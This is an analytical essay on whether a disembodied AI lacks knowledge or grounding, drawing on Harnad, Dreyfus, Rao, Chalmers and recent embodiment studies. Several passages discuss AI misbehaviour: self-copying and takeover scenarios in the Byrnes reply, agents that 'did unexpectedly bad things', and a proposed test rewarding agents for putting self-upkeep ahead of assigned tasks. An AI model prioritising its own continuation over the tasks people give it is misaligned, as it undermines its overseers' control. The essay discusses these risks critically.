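# Whether lacking a body would limit what an AI can know, and whether it would find ways around the limits

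## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Developers can train an AI system on more writing about ice than anyone could read in a lifetime, including the physics of friction, hospital advice on broken wrists and reviews of winter boots. The system will then answer most questions about ice well, even though it has never slipped on ice. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers have disagreed for about half a century over what, if anything, such a system is missing and whether that would limit it.

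Disembodied AI is software with no body of its own, though it may be connected to networks, tools or people. Embodiment means having a body through which a system senses and acts, and which it may have to maintain. One camp, which goes back to work by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon in the 1970s, treats intelligence as information processing that could run on any suitable machine. The other camp, embodied cognition, is a loose family of theories on which the body shapes thinking itself, including the concepts a creature has.

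The embodied side currently has a good deal of funding. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a wave of companies working on "world models", systems that learn how space and objects behave. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun each founded one of these companies. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is recruiting for similar work, according to Global Times' *Giving AI models bodies* (2026), on the view that general AI will need to understand and change the physical world.

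### The claim in three steps

People who say that an AI needs a body are usually making three claims at once.

1. A system without a body has gaps in its knowledge.
2. The gaps limit what the system can do.
3. The gaps last, because the system cannot see them or cannot fill them.

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), a proposal for a new approach to general AI, covers all three. It argues that acting on the world provides constraints on force, resistance and consequences "that no amount of textual description supplies", and that a system without them builds an incomplete picture of its surroundings and stays "forever locked in mimicry". It also acknowledges that a lot of human knowledge is second-hand, since a child can learn about hot stoves from a warning without being burned.

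Someone can accept that there are gaps without accepting the rest of the claim, and even the gaps are open to dispute. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that a model trained only on text may have internal states that refer to things in the world, while a model also trained on images might not. If they are right, lacking a body doesn't prove a gap in meaning.

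The gap may also be real but harmless. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, allow that physical intuition may need a body, but deny that intelligence needs physical intuition. They imagine a software agent that has to earn a certain sum of money in a fixed time. It sells code fixes and data processing, builds small programs to sell, works out which line of business pays best, and asks a cooperative person to do the few things it can't. It never needs to know what ice is like underfoot. Their conclusion depends on their definition of intelligence (motivation, prediction, a grasp of causes, learning from experience), as they acknowledge, and on the job being online. But the example is enough to show that a gap in what an agent knows need not be a handicap.

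A gap can also be a real disadvantage and still be temporary. In July 2026 Google DeepMind showed Gemini Robotics 2, software that controls a robot's whole body. The previous version mostly controlled robots from the waist up. *Google DeepMind wants to build an AI brain* (Rogers, 2026) describes robots running the new software that fetch snacks, change lightbulbs and tie knots. They still struggle with everyday chores. Even so, anyone who claims that the gaps will last needs a better reason than the equipment a model lacks this year.

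*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) is sympathetic to embodiment. It finds convergent evidence that human concepts rest on sensing and moving, but judges that this does not establish the full claim that a disembodied system could never reach general intelligence. That seems right, because how people acquire their concepts is limited evidence about whether there is another way to acquire them.

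### Disembodiment comes in degrees

A language model is a system that learns to predict text. It uses a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections are called "weights", and a training algorithm can adjust them. In pre-training, developers run an enormous amount of text through the network, which predicts each next word. When a prediction is poor, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the network's next prediction in a similar context slightly better. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, reports that pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing.

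Developers then post-train the model. They give it further examples from the area where they want it to improve, and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward sometimes reflects people's preferences. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. If the model writes a program that fails, for example, its weights change. The model therefore learns by a kind of trial and error as well as by reading, though this teaches it nothing about keeping its balance on a frozen step.

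A multimodal model takes in images, sound or video as well as text. *What General Intelligence Requires* calls current language models disembodied because their contact with the physical world runs "entirely through human-supplied description". This is accurate for a model trained only on text, but less accurate for one also trained on photographs, because a photograph of a frozen pond records glare and cracks that nobody thought to describe.

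An agent is a model that developers have connected to tools such as a memory, a web browser or a computer interface. It plans, acts and uses the result to plan its next step. This kind of agent has no skin, but it can fetch this morning's reading from a weather station and observe the consequences of what it does.

Even models attached to robots don't satisfy everyone. *What General Intelligence Requires* points out that the software in such robots usually starts from internet text and captioned pictures, with some training on movement added later, so words like "cup" and "gently" get most of their content from the web. *Embodied GPT-5.1* (2026) observes that multimodal models are good at breaking a task into parts but often overlook physical constraints. Some theorists want more than sensors and motors. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio holds that reason depends on a living body that has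 to keep itself within safe limits. Ma and Narayanan answer that survival is just a very difficult, very long-running goal, and that a sufficiently hard goal in a digital environment could have the same effect. Neither side has an example, since every intelligent creature so far has been alive.

Asking which channels connect a given system to the world, and what passes along them, is more useful than asking only whether it has a body.

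### Harnad's dictionary

The standard argument that text alone leaves something out comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. Suppose you had to learn Chinese as a second language from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Looking up characters would only lead you to more characters, never to what any of them means. Harnad thought this task difficult but perhaps not hopeless, because people who decipher ancient scripts manage something close to it. They can do so because they can test their guesses against a first language and a lifetime of experience.

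In the harder version, you must learn Chinese as your first language from the dictionary. Harnad thought this impossible because you would have nothing to test a guess against. He adds in a footnote that all of Chinese literature would be no more help than the dictionary.

Sensory grounding would help by connecting a symbol to what it stands for through perception or action. Harnad sketched how this might work. Seeing horses leaves inner copies of the shapes they cast on the eye, which are enough to tell one horse from another. Learning then filters these copies down to the features that distinguish horses from everything else, and the word "horse" attaches to those features. Once "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded in this way, someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one from the description "a horse with stripes".

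The zebra example matters for the claim about AI because it means that grounding can spread from grounded words to new ones. In *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), Alexandre Blondin-Massé and colleagues asked how many words a reader must already know to learn the rest from a dictionary without going in circles. A person from the tropics who has stepped on wet soap can learn much of what "ice" means from a description. By the same reasoning, a system with no grounded words has no grounding to pass on to new ones.

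Harnad's 1990 argument was aimed at the AI of the time, programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. He put neural networks in a different category and even proposed them as the mechanism that connects names to what is seen. A language model is a neural network that learns from symbols, so the 1990 categories do not settle whether the argument applies to it. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad is openly surprised by what ChatGPT can do, but he still holds that it lacks a direct sensorimotor link between words and things.

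Those two positions are consistent. In another footnote from 1990, Harnad wrote that grounding is, strictly speaking, a problem for people who want to model the mind and not for AI in general. Engineers have no reason to demand grounding if ungrounded symbols produce all the performance they want. Harnad did suspect that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. So the dictionary argument, if it is sound, shows that ungrounded symbols lack something but leaves open how much that limits performance. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller later raised a similar worry with an imaginary octopus that learns only from messages, while the philosopher David Chalmers has argued that a being could think without any senses.

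### Dreyfus on know-how

Hubert Dreyfus, also a philosopher, made a different objection, which was more about skill than meaning. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he wrote that a learner driver or dancer begins by following rules, slowly and awkwardly, and at some point hands control over to the body. After that, the body can produce the movement without the rules a scientist would use to describe it. For example, someone waves a hand about, happens to touch the thing they wanted, and repeats whatever they just did. Dreyfus concluded that whether AI is possible depends on whether an artificial agent with a body is possible. He was arguing against programs that calculated every movement from explicit rules, and robots have since become more like what he described. Rogers explains that engineers now let a robot attempt a task repeatedly and learn from the results. Some of that practice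 takes place in simulation, though, which Dreyfus did not allow for.

### Three kinds of gap

Meaning and skill are different things to lack, and plain facts are a third.

An experiential gap means not fully having a concept because one has never had the relevant experience. Colour is an example. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* notes that people can describe red to someone who has never seen it. A model trained only on text has many such descriptions but has never seen red. Philosophers dispute whether the model therefore lacks part of the concept or only the sensation.

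An informational gap is a fact that the available data neither records nor implies. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses the example of a pet's birthday. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs if it has enough labelled photographs, but no number of photographs will let it work out each animal's birthday. This has little to do with having a body, since a person who has never met the owner doesn't know the date either and could learn it from one message.

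A practical gap is a missing skill that depends on acting, seeing the result and correcting. The roboticist Martial Hebert told the Associated Press, in a story that ABC News republished, that chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug. Picking one up involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup.

People arguing about embodiment often switch from one of these to another. For example, "It has never felt cold, so it can't be trusted to say whether the road is safe" starts with an experience and ends with a fact. A road sensor would supply that fact without feeling cold.

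### Blind spots and workarounds

A blind spot is a gap in a system's knowledge that the system does not register. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's article, includes some small tests that asked language models about Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI researcher. A leading open model of the time gave confident wrong answers when asked for his birthday, and three popular models all got the title of his dissertation wrong. If the models had replied that they didn't know, they would still have lacked these facts, but the gaps would have been known ones rather than blind spots.

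A system registers a gap in its knowledge if it acts on it, by declining to answer, marking the answer as uncertain, asking somebody or looking it up. A general disclaimer is weak evidence of this. Plenty of text states that computers have no bodies, so a model can easily reproduce the statement and then, in the middle of a task, give advice that would make sense only if it had checked the floor. Blind spots provide most of the support for the third step of the claim, because a system has no reason to look for something it shows no sign of missing. They need not be permanent, since a failure can expose one or a person can point it out.

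Once a gap is known, it can be closed or worked around. Closing it means gaining what was missing. A workaround gets the result that the missing capacity would have given, without gaining that capacity. The term here refers only to overcoming a lack of knowledge, never to evading human oversight. Dreyfus mentions a blind man who has used a cane for so long that he no longer notices it and feels only the objects at its tip. The cane is a workaround because it lets him find the kerb without restoring his sight. He still can't use it to learn the colour of a traffic light.

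*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) applies much the same distinction to Harnad's problem. It argues that language models circumvent the problem rather than solve it. The text they learn from already has meaning because people with senses wrote it, so any grounding the models have comes from those people. That may be enough for answering questions about ice, but it helps less with things the writers never observed or never wrote down.

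The same three questions apply to any case offered for or against the claim, whether a thought experiment or a measurement: which kind of gap it shows, whether the system could know the gap is there, and whether the system could close the gap or get the same result another way. A case supports the whole claim only if the gap puts the system at some disadvantage and the answer to the second or third question will always be no.

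## Whether lacking a body makes an AI weaker or less safe

People who agree that an AI without a body is missing something can disagree about whether that is reassuring. The writer Venkatesh Rao finds it reassuring because he thinks that without a body, an AI trained on the internet will never become the kind of agent people fear. The neuroscientist Akila Kadambi and her co-authors are concerned that an AI without a body has nothing to restrain it.

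### Rao's argument

Rao (2022), in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, accepts the ordinary fears about AI. Drones can kill people and trading programs can lose billions, but engineers have dealt with dangerous machines before. He rejects the special fear of a superintelligence with intentions of its own. People arrive at that fear, he thinks, by taking traits they notice in themselves, such as intelligence or self-awareness, and imagining a much bigger version inside a computer. His argument runs roughly like this:

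1. An AI would be dangerous in a new way only if it had enhanced versions of these traits.
2. The traits make sense only in something that has experiences.
3. To have coherent experiences, it must learn from something with the structure of a world.
4. Text and pictures scraped from the internet lack that structure.
5. So a system trained on them won't become dangerous in a new way, however large it gets.

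In the second step, Rao borrows from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked what it is like for a bat to be a bat. Rao imagines someone replacing a salamander's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that do the same job. He is open to there being something it is like to be the resulting robot, so he doesn't insist that only living tissue can have experiences.

The third step involves bodies. Rao's "situatedness" means an AI occupies a particular position in space and time, with a boundary between it and everything else. His "embodiment" means the AI consists of matter it cares about and may try to protect or enlarge. This is stricter than having sensors and motors, so a factory arm that is indifferent to damage would be situated but not embodied.

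Rao thinks a creature with a place in the world gets unusually orderly sensations, which vary with distance. It can handle nearby things and learn their shape in three dimensions. Things further off shift predictably as it moves, and clouds and mountains show only a little depth. An infant can use these differences to work out where its own body stops. Scraped data, Rao writes, "isn't about anything, the way an infant's visual field is about the world". A model might get some sense of time from the order of its training examples, but no sense of distance or of its own edges. Rao thinks it would have something like a dream at best, and expects any resulting danger to look more like a psychotic person attacking with a brick than a superhuman plan.

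The fourth step is too strong. A street map is about a street, and a photograph of the street preserves which objects stand in front of which. The internet does differ from an infant's experience because no single viewpoint moves continuously through all of it, but that is a smaller difference than being about nothing.

Rao himself also weakens the link to bodies by allowing that there may be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It had no matter to protect and no place in a room, but it did have an environment that responded to its moves. So by his own example, a body is only one way to get the structure he wants.

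### What the replies leave standing

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied by granting, for the sake of argument, that an AI needs a body before it can make plans, recover when they fail and invent new technology. He argued that people know how to build robots, so sooner or later they will train such an AI. Another reader posted a question from Byrnes beneath Rao's essay, asking whether Rao believes that nobody will ever build this AI, that it won't want to crush humanity, or that it won't be able to. Byrnes rejects all three claims. He has also suggested that a virtual body in a simulation might suffice, in which case the AI could copy itself wherever there was enough computing power.

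In this reply, Byrnes disputes none of Rao's premises, only his reassuring conclusion. Rao offers little to counter it. He describes much the same path, in which developers put an AI in a robot or give it orderly sensory data, but he thinks this is about as likely to lead to a genuine problem as we are to discover that ghosts are real. He gives no argument for that estimate. Byrnes does concede that there would be some delay, because robots break and practise slowly.

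Other readers disputed the fourth step. One pointed out that the internet is full of webcams, seismographs and satellites. A system connected to them could look through electron microscopes and telescopes, and could act through factory arms and traffic lights. This reply doesn't challenge Rao's view that an agent needs contact with a world, only the claim that the internet fails to provide it. It works better for an agent with live connections than for a model trained on an old copy of the web. Ten thousand sensors also wouldn't give the system a single vantage point or anything to protect, though a weather service makes useful forecasts without a single vantage point.

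Even the old copy of the web seems to contain more about bodies than Rao allows. In *From text to motion*, researchers connected the language model GPT-4 to a humanoid robot, Alter3. Without additional training, the model turned actions such as pretending to take a selfie into steps and then into code for the robot's movements. It could also make the robot imitate animals and ghosts. Miming is easier than gripping, since a mimed selfie only has to look right to onlookers, but GPT-4 still positioned the robot's arms roughly correctly without ever having had arms itself.

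Rao's weakest premise is the second, that intelligence and intention require experience. One reader pointed out that the usual arguments about dangerous AI have very little to do with consciousness. Another asked why a machine could beat everyone at chess but not at politics or war. Rao's answer in the essay is that a board game is a closed world where the map and the territory are the same thing. Rao adds that looking many moves ahead proves little, because a printed bus timetable arguably does so too. But one reader objected that if roadworks close a street, the timetable is wrong and can't correct itself. A program that notices the closure and finds another route has the ability that matters here, whether or not it experiences anything.

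Software without a body has already caused trouble. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) describes a quarrel over a security incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote about the agents as a series of secret civilisations. Anil Seth, who studies consciousness, called this account "dangerously misleading", which is close to Rao's complaint. Yet Seth agreed that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things" and that developers need much better testing and containment. Rao could treat the incident as an ordinary engineering problem, but the agents caused it without bodies and without anyone having settled whether they have inner lives.

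### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan base their argument on the kind of case that Rao concedes. They define an agent as anything that continuously senses and acts in an environment, which may be entirely digital. Embodiment, in their terms, is spatial presence in the physical world, whether or not the agent cares about that world. Symbols are grounded when they have consistent, causal links to something outside the symbols, so grounding need not involve the physical senses. For example, the command "delete" could be grounded for an agent that runs it and finds the file gone.

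They then ask what is needed for each of the four properties that, on their account, make up intelligence. Motivation needs a ranking of some states as better than others. Symbols alone don't provide one, so it has to come from outside, for example from people's ratings of a model's answers. Prediction needs no grounding, since language models predict text from its statistics. To understand causes, an agent has to act and see what changes, which it can do with software tools. Learning from experience also needs a ranking, along with a method of finding better states, and programs have managed this in chess and Go. None of the four properties needs a body, so intelligence doesn't either.

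The argument is weakest where it deals with physical intuition. Ma and Narayanan say that intelligence is mastery of one's own environment, so an agent that exists only online can do without a feel for weight and friction. But they also rely on five published definitions of intelligence, and the first, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is about how well an agent achieves goals "in a wide range of environments". By that definition, an agent that copes online but not in a kitchen can still be intelligent, but it is less intelligent than it would be if it could cope in both.

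Ma and Narayanan also argue that a system could learn physical intuition from pictures and sound. Researchers have trained systems that pick up concepts such as gravity from visual input alone. But Ma and Narayanan concede that learning this way is "extremely inefficient" and that a body may be the only tractable way to do it. They expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems. For predicting what AI will be able to do in practice, that concession matters more than proof that a system could learn without a body.

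Their imagined online business also depends on its cooperative human more than it first appears, because the human transfers the money and passes the identity checks. So the example shows that an agent can manage without a body of its own as long as a human acts on its behalf.

Having no body has advantages too. *The body in language, the language beyond the body*, which argues that the body plays a graded role in language, notes that developers can train a language model on vast amounts of data much faster than it could learn by acting. Whether an AI is weaker without a body therefore depends on the job, since it is at a disadvantage in physical work such as cooking but probably has an advantage in work that relies on reading, such as library research.

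Ma and Narayanan also remark, as a point about definitions, that an "uncaring computer algorithm" could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. Kadambi and her colleagues see competence without care as the danger.

### The "body gap"

*Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, a 2025 preprint by Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh, Antonio Damasio and colleagues, divides embodiment into two kinds. External embodiment is interaction with the world, through a robot or in a simulation. Internal embodiment is a lasting model of one's own internal state. Nearly all the work in AI so far has gone into the external kind. The neuroscience journal *Neuron* published the group's later paper on 1 April 2026, according to McNulty (2026) in *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world*. UCLA Health's press release, *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'*,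 calls what is missing the "body gap".

In people, nerves carry signals about temperature, blood sugar and other conditions from the organs to the brain, which works to keep each within a narrow range. The signals also affect what a person attends to, remembers and feels. According to *Shared worlds, shared minds*, this is because organisms learn what matters to them by sensing their internal states. A glass of water, for example, matters more to a thirsty person. Kadambi and colleagues also describe a dinner guest who asks, "Where is the salt?" The listener recognises a request, knows where their hand is and has a grip ready before the guest has finished speaking. They argue that a multimodal model has only the sentence to process.

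Most of their evidence that this matters concerns vision. If you attach a dozen lights to a person's joints and film the person in the dark, viewers see a human figure at once. Google's Gemini 2.0 called a still picture of such dots a constellation. Later versions did better, but all the models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed when the picture was tilted by 20 degrees.

In a companion study, *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*, Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025) turned 228 recorded actions into moving dots. They asked six models to choose the right description from three and, in a second test, to describe the action freely. Averaged across the two tests, the models' scores ranged from about 28% to 50%, while people scored about 93%. On the three-way choice, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named the actions of single figures 29% of the time,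 below the 33% expected from guessing.

These numbers need caution because the human results come from only two people, and the models received just eight consecutive frames per clip, each 128 pixels square, which may not show much of a movement like the chicken dance. The study also lists coarse video sampling and poor integration of different inputs as technical causes. *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reversed the task and asked 53 models to produce moving-dot figures. More than 90% of them failed to produce a basic human shape. Lacking a body may not explain that failure, since many people who walk well couldn't write down the coordinates of their knees.

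A bigger problem is that UCLA Health attributes the human ability to a lifetime of bodily experience, but says in the same passage that even newborns can recognise these figures. A newborn has kicked in the womb but has never walked. If newborns can recognise the figures, much of the ability may come from an inborn template of the human form, shaped by evolution, and developers could perhaps give a model such a template without giving it a body.

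Newer tests give mixed evidence. In *GestaltBench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models pictures in which viewers have to assemble a whole from scattered parts. The best model averaged 30%, against 66% for seven people, and newer versions weren't reliably better than older ones. But a missing body doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Models did very badly at finding words hidden in scenery, where the best scored 8% and people 83%, yet having limbs probably doesn't help anyone read a hidden word. On animals drawn in sparse black and white patches, the best model beat the people by 88% to 71%. The comparison also somewhat favours people, because the researchers had removed any picture that people couldn't recognise.

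*Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) fits the bodily explanation better. The study paired 200 questions about videos with simpler questions that checked whether a model had seen the necessary object. Six of the seven models answered 70% to 86% of the simpler questions correctly but scored 32 to 50 percentage points lower on the main ones. Some could not identify where a golf ball ended up relative to a particular person. A model might learn to picture a scene from someone else's position by having a body or by getting more practice with moving scenes, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

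### From missing needs to missing brakes

A separate argument concerns safety. Marco Iacoboni, a senior author of the *Neuron* paper, told UCLA Health that without internal costs an AI has "no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors, resist manipulation or behave consistently". Kadambi similarly told McNulty that a living thing has to stay stable to survive, and that this restrains what it does. A language model has no equivalent of the fatigue that makes a climber turn back, so it answers just as readily however many questions it has already answered.

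That claim depends on the word "intrinsic". Developers already penalise bad answers during training, and the penalties change the model's weights, but the model faces no penalty at the moment it answers. It is unclear whether such a penalty would make it more careful, since people have bodies and are often overconfident, and fatigue causes some mistakes while preventing others.

Kadambi and colleagues say that nobody has yet given a multimodal model internal embodiment in the biological sense, so they have no example of it making a model safer. They cite a study in which neural networks became more efficient when they also had to predict their own internal activity, but those networks were classifying images. The closest evidence about behavior comes from simulations of simple agents that have to keep an internal variable, such as energy, within bounds. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial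 Behavior* (2025), agents learned to help a partner when the partner's internal state directly affected their own, but not when they could only observe it.

That result is interesting, but the setup nearly guarantees it. An agent rewarded only for maintaining its own energy has no reason to feed a partner until the partner's hunger harms it too. A designer could try to get the same behaviour without reference to bodies by rewarding the agent directly for the partner's welfare.

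The rest of the *Neuron* programme consists of proposals for feedback inside the model, training on simulated bodily signals, and new tests. In one test, an agent would have a fluctuating energy level or temperature and would have to take actions such as resting or looking for food "even when they conflict with external task goals". A high score would mean that the agent sometimes puts its own upkeep ahead of the job people gave it. That should worry anyone who took Rao seriously. For Rao, caring about one's own matter is part of what could turn a harmless text machine into an agent worth fearing, whereas the *Neuron* programme presents it as a safety feature.

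One side worries that a system with nothing at stake may be careless, and the other that a system with something at stake may defend it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, firmly holds the second view. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he describes AIs as "internally hollow" and says they must remain so, because people may be unable to control a system that believes it has rights. He objects to training that encourages a model to think it may be conscious. Such training is much closer to giving a model a simulated need for food than to giving it a signal that tracks uncertainty.

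### Values that people can't report

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks that AI researchers neglect human bodies. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act on human values, usually infer those values from what people say or choose. Miller objects that this captures only the brain's values, and the brain is about 2% of a person's weight. The rest of the body regulates blood pressure, fights cancer and sustains pregnancies. In his view, these processes have goals in the sense that a thermostat does, and an AI should respect them as values.

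Sometimes the brain and the body conflict. A girl with anorexia may tell an AI assistant that she shouldn't eat today, while her heart rhythm and blood salts indicate that she is in danger. Miller doesn't think the body should always take priority. A dying patient in constant pain may reasonably refuse treatment that would keep the body alive longer. In other cases the brain lacks information about the body. A martial artist who asks a sparring robot to go all out can't tell it how much pressure her elbow will take.

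It's debatable whether a liver has values, or whether its condition matters only because a person will suffer if it fails. Either way, an AI that asks people what they want will miss things they can't tell it, so it has an informational gap.

 

Having a body wouldn't teach an AI what is inside a human one. People have always had bodies and, as Miller points out, still had to dissect corpses to learn what was inside them. A robot would learn even less from its own body, since it has no organs such as a liver. Miller proposes using medical knowledge and sensors that monitor the human body, and software can use both. He worries that biologists won't understand the body well enough before very capable AI arrives. One reader answered that an AI with a general rule against hurting bodies could be gentle, or decline to spar, while it learned the details.

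### Having an internal state or imitating one

UCLA Health reports that the proposed internal signals need not copy biology. They would persist over time, track things like uncertainty, confidence and processing load, and influence what the system does. It is unclear whether they would close the gap left by lacking a body or only reproduce a body's effects.

A delivery drone that flies home when its battery runs low has the practical benefit that an animal gets from hunger. It can run out of power, and a low-battery signal makes it change course. Nobody has a reason to think that the drone feels hungry, so the signal doesn't narrow any experiential gap. A number labelled "energy" in a language model's software is a weaker case. It falls because a programmer wrote a rule, and nothing happens at zero unless the programmer wrote another one. The number imitates a need, though it might still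 produce useful caution.

Behaviour won't settle whether a state is felt. *The Pain Axis*, a study discussed in Salvaggio's *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research* (2026), found that language models behave as if they were in pain under some conditions. The study does not claim that they consciously experience pain, but some commentators took it as evidence that they do. A developer then built a "torture chamber" that used a similar signal to push small models towards the language of pain.

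Macrine (2026) hypothesizes in *The Embodied Hijack* that people react this way because, until recently, only vulnerable living creatures could hold a fluent conversation. Human brains therefore treat fluency as a sign of such a creature, even when the listener knows there isn't one. If that's right, a model that reports exhaustion will get sympathy and trust whether or not anything in it is running low. This is the strongest part of Rao's complaint about projection.

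Uncertainty is the most promising item on the list. Unlike hunger, it can track something real in a model without a simulated body, because the model's answers can be wrong. McNulty reports that the *Neuron* paper expresses the hope that internal states will lead an AI to defer an answer or look for more information when it would otherwise guess. A good error signal might produce this behavior on its own. To find out whether bodily needs add anything, researchers would have to compare a model that has only the error signal with one that also has to satisfy a simulated hunger.

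## A thinker that has never had senses

Ma and Narayanan's software agent has no body, but it can run a command and check the result. David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, considers a more extreme case, a mind that has never sensed anything. He argues that such a mind is possible and could think about a great deal. He first gave the paper as an address to the American Philosophical Association in January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release.

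The question is much older than AI. Thomas Aquinas held that nothing is in the intellect that was not first in the senses, and David Hume traced every simple idea back to a sense impression. Plato and Descartes thought the intellect could work without the senses.

### The argument against language models

Chalmers sets out the case against thinking in language models like this:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
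2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

The second premise, which Chalmers calls the sense-thought thesis, is that necessarily, if a being thinks at a certain time, it was able to sense at that time or earlier. The words "or earlier" allow for someone who loses every sense and goes on thinking with what they already have. The word "necessarily" extends the thesis to every possible thinker, so a single possible counterexample would refute it. Aristotle and Aquinas accepted the thesis for humans but not for angels or God. Chalmers mostly sets the human case aside because the wider thesis is the one that applies to AI.

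Chalmers defines sensing broadly. A capacity counts as a sense if it takes in information from outside, produces sensory experience, or represents things in a picture-like way. That includes feeling where one's limbs are but excludes noticing one's own thoughts. Because so much counts as sensing, the thesis is harder to refute, which is fair to the view he is attacking. The definition also casts doubt on the first premise, since a language model takes in text from outside. But Chalmers doesn't rely on that, because he thinks the second premise is false whether or not taking in text counts as sensing.

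### Avicenna's floating man

In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna, or Ibn Sina, imagined a man who comes into existence all at once, fully grown, floating in air or empty space. The man can't see anything or feel a breeze, and his limbs are spread so that they don't touch each other. Avicenna thought the man would still affirm his own existence, but not that of his limbs or anything else. On a common reading, Avicenna wanted to show that the self is distinct from the body. Matthew of Aquasparta later used the same case to argue that self-awareness doesn't require knowledge from the senses.

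The floating man is not quite the counterexample Chalmers needs, because he has senses and isn't using them. If someone uncovered his eyes, he would see. He may also feel his heartbeat, or be able to picture things. Chalmers therefore defines a "pure thinker" as a being that can think but has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery.

There has probably never been a human pure thinker. Helen Keller, whom people sometimes mention, became deaf and blind after birth and still had touch, taste and smell. Chalmers expects that a person born without any working senses, including the bodily ones, would never learn to think. His example therefore has to be something like the AI in Robert Sawyer's novel *Wake*, which gradually begins to think without senses.

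### From conceivable to possible

Chalmers starts by imagining an AI system with no inputs or outputs that judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Nothing in that description is obviously contradictory. His principle is that if we can conceive of something in this way, it is possible, unless there is a "defeater", which is a reason to think either that we aren't really conceiving of it or that conceiving of it is a poor guide to whether it is possible in this case.

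The most important kind of defeater would be a hidden fact about what thinking is. For comparison, people could once imagine water without hydrogen, but water turned out to be H2O, so they were imagining some other clear liquid. Thinking might similarly turn out to be a process that needs senses. The AI would then be doing something that only resembles thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He doubts that the concept of thinking works this way, and adds that an AI that schminks would be on a par with a human who thinks. The second point matters more for what an AI can do, because a proof about prime numbers is still a proof if the AI reached it by schminking.

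Several theories of the mind are candidates for the hidden fact. Each has a weak version about some thoughts and a strong version about all of them. The weak version doesn't rule out a pure thinker, who could still have the other thoughts. Chalmers sums up the problem in his slides for the address, *Can Large Language Models Think?* (2023): "weak version doesn't suffice, strong version isn't plausible".

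Concept empiricism holds that concepts consist partly of sensory material. This is easy to believe of "red", but it would rule out a thinker that has never had senses only if it were also true of abstract concepts such as "two". The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz have defended this stronger claim for humans. Chalmers replies that the evidence on abstract subjects such as mathematics strongly favours concepts that aren't tied to any sense, and that even Barsalou allows that an AI might have such concepts.

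Externalism holds that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. When people there say "water", they mean that liquid, even if they know no chemistry. Tyler Burge extended the point to any concept, even "two", when speakers rely on their community to fix the word's meaning. But a thinker who relies on nobody could still judge that two plus two is four, and neither argument shows otherwise.

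Chalmers and Andy Clark proposed the extended mind thesis, which holds that tools such as notebooks can be part of a person's thinking. Their argument compares what a notebook does with what goes on inside the head, so it assumes some thinking takes place without tools.

According to embodied and enactive theories, bodily processes or movement are part of thinking. In the strong versions, this would have to be true even of mental arithmetic. Chalmers accepts that arithmetic may involve mental action, but finds it much less plausible that it requires the ability to move. He cites recent reviews of the evidence that also favour weak versions of these theories.

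### Doubts about the pure thinker

Some researchers defend the strong version of embodiment. Mahon (2015) quotes the psychologist Arthur Glenberg, who says that embodied theories account for abstract thought perfectly well and that the burden of proof is on anyone who separates thought from action. Mahon answers that a theory with a strict division between concepts and the sensory and motor systems can explain the same data. Their dispute is about people, though, so Chalmers's argument could hold even if Glenberg is right. Chalmers could also accept the title of a comment by Chemero (2023), *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied*, because a mind can differ from a human one and still think.

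To refute him, a critic has to show that any thinker would need a body. *What General Intelligence Requires* comes closer to showing this when it argues that the legal concepts of harm, assault and battery presuppose a subject with a body that someone can injure or restrain. The victim must have such a body, but it is less clear that someone thinking about the victim must have one too. A being that had only read court judgments could learn which kinds of contact count as battery, though it would have to rely on other people's reports that being hit hurts.

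Ma and Narayanan hold that understanding causes requires interaction, which raises a different problem, since a pure thinker can't act on anything outside itself. It might still get the idea of a cause by trying one route to a proof, seeing that route fail and trying another. But that would give it very little practice at telling causes from coincidences in the outside world.

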